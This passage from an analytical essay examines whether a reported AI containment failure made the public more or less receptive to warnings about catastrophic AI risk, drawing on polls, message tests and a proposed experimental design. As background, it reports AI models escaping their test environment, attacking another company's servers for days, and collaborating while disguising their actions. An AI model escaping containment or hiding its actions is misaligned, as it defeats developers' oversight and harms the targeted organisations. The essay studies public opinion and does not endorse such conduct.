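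We can't solve this by comparing people who had heard of the breach with people who hadn't. People who follow AI news probably differed from the rest before the breach, and they would also have heard more of the September warnings.

Some effects of the breach may have come through later events rather than through a change in how people respond to arguments. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models in August, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of that month. If Altman called for a slowdown partly because of the breach, then the breach led to more warnings. People could then become more worried even if each warning affected them no more than it would have before, and in a poll this would look like sensitisation.

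The pauses are also hard to interpret, because they might reassure some people that a company can stop when it needs to and convince others that OpenAI no longer trusts its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. AP-NORC conducted its interviews during that pause, so its results came after a second containment failure as well as the first.

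Much of the concern is about issues unrelated to containment, such as jobs. In the Pew survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. Data centres had also become an issue in the midterm elections, and opposition to one being built nearby might be enough for someone to tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast.

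Only ten weeks after autonomous agents had attacked a company, Quinnipiac partly separated these fears by asking people to choose between them. It found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. OpenAI's explanation may have made some people less receptive to warnings about autonomous agents, or they may always have feared human misuse more. We can't tell which, because we have no earlier answers to the same question.

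Politics might also lead some people to resist the warnings. President Trump dismissed fears of extinction and argued that slowing down would help China. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and in the YouGov poll 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called its risks very serious. In June the two parties had been much closer on whether people might lose control of AI, although that was a different question. Republicans who dismissed Amodei's warning may have been following a president they trust rather than applying a lesson from the breach. Similar shares of both parties still wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

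Low trust in AI companies would have made OpenAI's reassurance less effective as a refutation. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, yet about half of respondents in the Politico poll believed the leaders' warnings were sincere. People might well doubt a company when it says its product is safe but believe it when it says the product is dangerous, because such a warning seems to be against its interests.

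### Whether the breach was a weak dose

An AI incident can be a weak challenge either because it does little harm or because it gives people little reason to doubt that developers are in control.

The July breach was fairly weak in the first way. The models copied some private data and gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers, but nobody was reported hurt and OpenAI's customers lost no data. It was strong evidence about control, however, because AI models from a leading company had escaped their test environment and attacked another company for days without their developer realising. Someone who believed that developers would immediately notice such an attack had good reason to reconsider.

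The challenge also grew stronger over time. In July, the incident looked like the work of one or two agents. By September, Defense One (2026) was reporting that hundreds of agents had collaborated and disguised their actions, and it quoted Cotra's judgement that the incident was "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of AI agents misbehaving. In McGuire's experiments, the objection did not grow stronger after he had refuted it, whereas people who had accepted the July explanation later learned that it covered only part of what had happened. This could have weakened their trust in the next explanation too.

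People therefore heard different accounts of the incident, some more alarming than others. Someone who read only one article, on 22 July, heard of a strange hacking incident that two companies had dealt with together, and may be the best candidate for inoculation. Someone who read METR's findings in late August got a much more alarming account, along with OpenAI's admission that the incident was a warning shot. Pollsters would need to ask people what they remembered of the incident to find out whether these groups responded differently to the warnings in September.

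For the many Americans who already doubted that AI was under control, the breach confirmed a suspicion instead of attacking a belief.

For these reasons, public opinion after July is stronger evidence about large, contested incidents than about small ones. A better natural test would be a failure that a company explained fully within a day or two, that investigators later found to be no worse than it first seemed, and that still got enough coverage for most people to hear about both the failure and the explanation.

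## What message tests on AI risk show, and how to test for inoculation

People heard too many different accounts of the July breach for polls to show how it affected their response to later warnings. Researchers have more control when they choose the message and question the same people before and after it, as a few have done with arguments about catastrophic AI risk. Their results show roughly how far such arguments shift the views of people who have had no special preparation, and so how much persuasion inoculation could prevent.

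### How far the argument moves people

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at the start and end of the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

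The researchers could match the answers of 89 people, whose average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table groups them by how much they said they had already heard about the subject and leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Unchanged | Estimate fell | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
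| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew the arguments best changed their estimates least. Earlier encounters may have inoculated them, or they may have already weighed the arguments and had no reason to change their minds on hearing them again. Attendees familiar with the arguments did not start with significantly higher or lower estimates than newcomers, so they had not already reached the top of the scale. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to know whether people had previously heard the arguments refuted or had only heard them. The figure for experts depends on two people who lowered their estimates.

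These attendees also differed from the general public. They had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement. Only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both surveys, and those who disliked the event may have been less likely to complete the second. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk.

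The event may itself have inoculated the audience, but against reassurance rather than warnings. Kestin put objections to Soares, such as the idea that language models might understand human values well because they learn from human writing. If Soares answered them convincingly, the audience heard a refutational defence of the belief that AI is dangerous. That could have made them harder to reassure after the next incident, but nobody tested them again later.

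Shorter messages also seem to raise concern. In a pilot study by Wilson, described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who were "much more concerned". This is weak evidence, because asking people whether a message changed their mind encourages them to say yes. An experiment by Hoes and Gilardi provides better evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they found stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophes without reducing concern about the harm AI does now.

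Experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Each read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI that did not mention existential risk. Field measured agreement with nine statements before and after the reading and found a slight shift towards concern, too small to distinguish from chance.

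Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews and may be defensive about them, but the sample was too small to show this. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each text if they were evenly divided. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a very large difference, around 0.85 standard deviations. If the warnings had as much effect as a typical inoculation message, Field would probably have missed it.

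In the same survey, 35% of experts agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which is the belief that inoculation would protect. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. Some experts may be confident about the off switch because they have rarely heard the case against it, much as McGuire thought students were confident about toothbrushing. Or people who already doubted the off switch may have been more likely to read about oversight.

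### Whether extinction is a poor message

An argument can change what people believe without motivating them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction are a poor way to mobilise the public because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth accelerates, and struggle to connect an AI takeover with their own lives.

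In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, they chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs and children ranked highest and existential risk ranked last, though among people aged 18 to 24 existential risk ranked fourth.

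This method ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if people find all six persuasive. The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, and did not measure whether any message changed beliefs about AI. Someone could become convinced that AI might kill everyone and still be more willing to sign a petition about their job, so the results are compatible with the Harvard ones. The researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations, which have a practical interest in choosing a theme. Their three messages about extinction may also not be the best anyone could write.

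Trippenbach and colleagues propose that people avoid the thought of extinction. If so, avoidance might explain a calm public without any inoculation, because even people who had never heard of an AI incident would then dismiss the warning.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after well-publicised warnings from scientists and company leaders, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting on suicides linked to chatbots. A specific event that people could picture seems to have drawn more interest than a general warning. This doesn't show whether the event changed how people responded to arguments about catastrophe, but a consultancy happened to find some evidence on that question a year later.

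### The Engagious dial tests

In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a message to show how they feel about it from moment to moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Conservative and liberal men and women took part in focus groups. Engagious is paid to refine messages for businesses and advocacy groups, according to the page for its *Swing Voter Project*.

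In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had never heard of the breach, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that people who might have dismissed the later part of the script as scaremongering now found it plausible.

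This looks like sensitisation, because the script described the breach before the possible catastrophes and people then responded more strongly to the warning. It is the closest thing to direct evidence on the question, and it counts against inoculation.

This is still weak evidence. Engagious does not say who paid for the tests, how many people were in each group or what the dial scores were, so nobody else can judge how big the effect was. The two rounds also differed in several ways. The second script replaced the claim that AI is making people "dumber", which had not worked well, with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, then described a real case. Raising an objection and answering it might have made the warning more convincing by itself. Conservatives may also have responded better simply because the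 second round no longer featured three technology executives.

The story could also have worked because it was vivid. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post about a 2023 experiment with invented stories, recommends vividness to increase concern. If an invented escape would have persuaded the focus groups equally well, the effect had little to do with learning that the incident was real.

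Most importantly, the script contained no reassurance. Participants heard that models had escaped, hacked other computers and engaged in deception, but not the company's explanation of how it had responded. In inoculation theory's terms, they received a challenge without a refutation, which McGuire would not have expected to protect anyone against later warnings. The tests therefore suggest what happens when campaigners tell people about an incident, but not what happens when a company tells them first.

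### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have shown people a minor AI incident, reassured them and then presented an argument for catastrophic risk. Two surveys contain parts of this design. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) randomly gave people one of 24 descriptions of an AI system in use, with or without an account of how it failed. It then asked about possible consequences and who should deal with them, but did not then present an argument about catastrophe. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measured people's attitudes before and after they read material about AI risks. The material varied in the type of system it described and in whether it described the system as if it were human. Neither survey included the sequence of challenge, refutation and later attack that a test of inoculation needs.

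A suitable experiment would have two sessions. In the first, people would rate how strongly they agree that developers will be able to keep even very advanced AI under control. The researchers would then give each person one of four articles at random.

| Article | What it would contain | Parallel in McGuire's research |
|---|---|---|
| Incident with reassurance | A model escapes and engineers contain it. The company states the worry that it cannot control its models, then answers it. | Refutational defence |
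| Incident alone | The same escape and containment, with no explanation | Challenge without a refutation |
| Reassurance alone | How the company tests, monitors and shuts down its models, with no mention of an escape | Supportive defence |
| Neither | An unrelated subject | No treatment |

Both versions of the incident should report that engineers contained the model. Otherwise, only the group that read the reassuring refutation would learn that the incident ended well, and researchers could not separate the refutation's effect from the comfort people take in a near miss.

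After reading, people would rate the belief again. They would return a week later, which is long enough for them to look for reasons to support the belief, as McGuire proposed they do. A randomly chosen third of each group would then read a familiar argument, another third a novel argument and the rest another unrelated article. Everyone would then rate the belief a final time. This gives the three measurements that Fransen and colleagues recommend: before the treatment, after it and after the attack.

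The groups that read no argument are necessary because belief may drift during the week, for example if a reassurance wears off or people see other news about AI. Everyone in the Dutch replication read an attack, so some of the fall in belief among students who had read a supportive defence could have been a temporary boost fading. With a comparison group, researchers can measure that drift and subtract it.

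The familiar argument would be that the escape proves developers cannot control their systems. The novel argument would be that engineers can contain today's models, but that this will stop working once a model can understand its safeguards and get around them. Researchers should first test both arguments on untreated people and revise them until they lower belief by a similar amount. If one were much weaker, the reassurance would have a smaller drop in belief to prevent.

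Testing the familiar argument raises a problem that McGuire didn't face. The argument has to describe the escape, because half of the participants will not have read about it. The escape will be new evidence to them. The other participants took it into account a week earlier, so they may respond less to the argument even if they aren't resistant to it. The fairest comparison for this argument is between people who read about the incident with the reassurance and those who read about it alone, because both groups already know of the escape. The novel argument avoids the problem if it leaves the escape out.

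To make sure that no participant already knew about the incident, the researchers could invent one, provided they told participants the truth at the end. Some participants would remember the real breach in July, but random assignment should spread them evenly across the groups.

Researchers should also decide whom to include before anyone reads an article, so that they don't exclude people because the incident alarmed them. They could recruit mainly people who start with some confidence that AI will stay under control, and a separate sample of people who doubt it. They should mainly measure belief about control rather than support for regulation, because participants in the first Engagious round supported its proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

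### How many people it would need

The inoculation effect is the difference between how much belief falls among untreated people and how much it falls among treated people, which statisticians call an interaction. Estimating it requires the averages of four groups, each with its own sampling error, so the test needs many more people than a comparison of two groups.

Let d be the size of the interaction in standard deviations and n the number of people in each group. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level:

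n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 31.4 ÷ d²

The 4 comes from the four averages, 1.96 from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

If the effect size d is 0.42, about the average advantage of inoculation over no treatment in earlier research, each group needs roughly 180 people. If d is 0.22, the average advantage over a supportive message, each needs roughly 650. It is safer to plan for 0.22, because it corresponds to the comparison between an incident with reassurance and reassurance alone, and because companies' statements will usually be less carefully written than psychologists' messages.

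The basic test has four groups, so it needs about 720 people to detect the larger effect and 2,600 to detect the smaller one. The full design has 12 groups, one for each combination of four articles and three second readings, so it needs about 2,160 people for the larger effect and 7,800 for the smaller one. Some people will not come back for the second session. Fransen and colleagues invited 844 students to theirs and could use the answers of 679, a loss of about 20%. At that rate, researchers would have to start the full design with about 2,700 people for the larger effect or 9,750 for the smaller one.

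It is even harder to show that a reassurance protects better against the familiar argument than against the novel one. If the effects were 0.42 and 0.21, detecting the difference of 0.21 would take just over 700 people in each group.

### What each result would mean

The table uses invented figures to show three possible results for the novel argument. Each figure is how many points the argument lowers belief on a 100-point scale, after subtracting any change in the matching group that read no argument.

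| First article | Inoculation | Sensitisation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated subject | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reassurance alone | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Incident alone | 11 | 15 | 10 |
| Incident with reassurance | 5 | 14 | 10 |

In the first column, the warning shifts the views of people who read about the incident with the reassurance half as much as it shifts the views of people who read neither. The inoculation effect is 10 − 5, or 5 points. Neither the incident nor the reassurance gives much protection by itself, as McGuire's theory would predict. In the second column, the effect is 10 − 14, or −4 points, because the incident made people more responsive to the warning and the reassurance barely reduced this. In the third column, the effect is zero.

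Other patterns would be harder to label. If the argument lowered belief by only 5 points among people who read about the incident alone, they would be resistant, but not because of the refutation, which they hadn't read. They might have taken comfort in the good outcome. If reassurance alone worked as well as the combination, companies could protect the belief without any incident.

People would quite likely resist the familiar argument but not the other, because McGuire's refutations worked much better against the arguments they had answered than against others. That would be real inoculation, but too narrow to make a serious case for catastrophic risk less persuasive.

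A result near zero would be informative only in a large study. With 180 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the basic interaction would extend about 0.29 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would still be consistent with enough inoculation or sensitisation to matter. With 650 people in each group, the interval would extend about 0.15 standard deviations either side.
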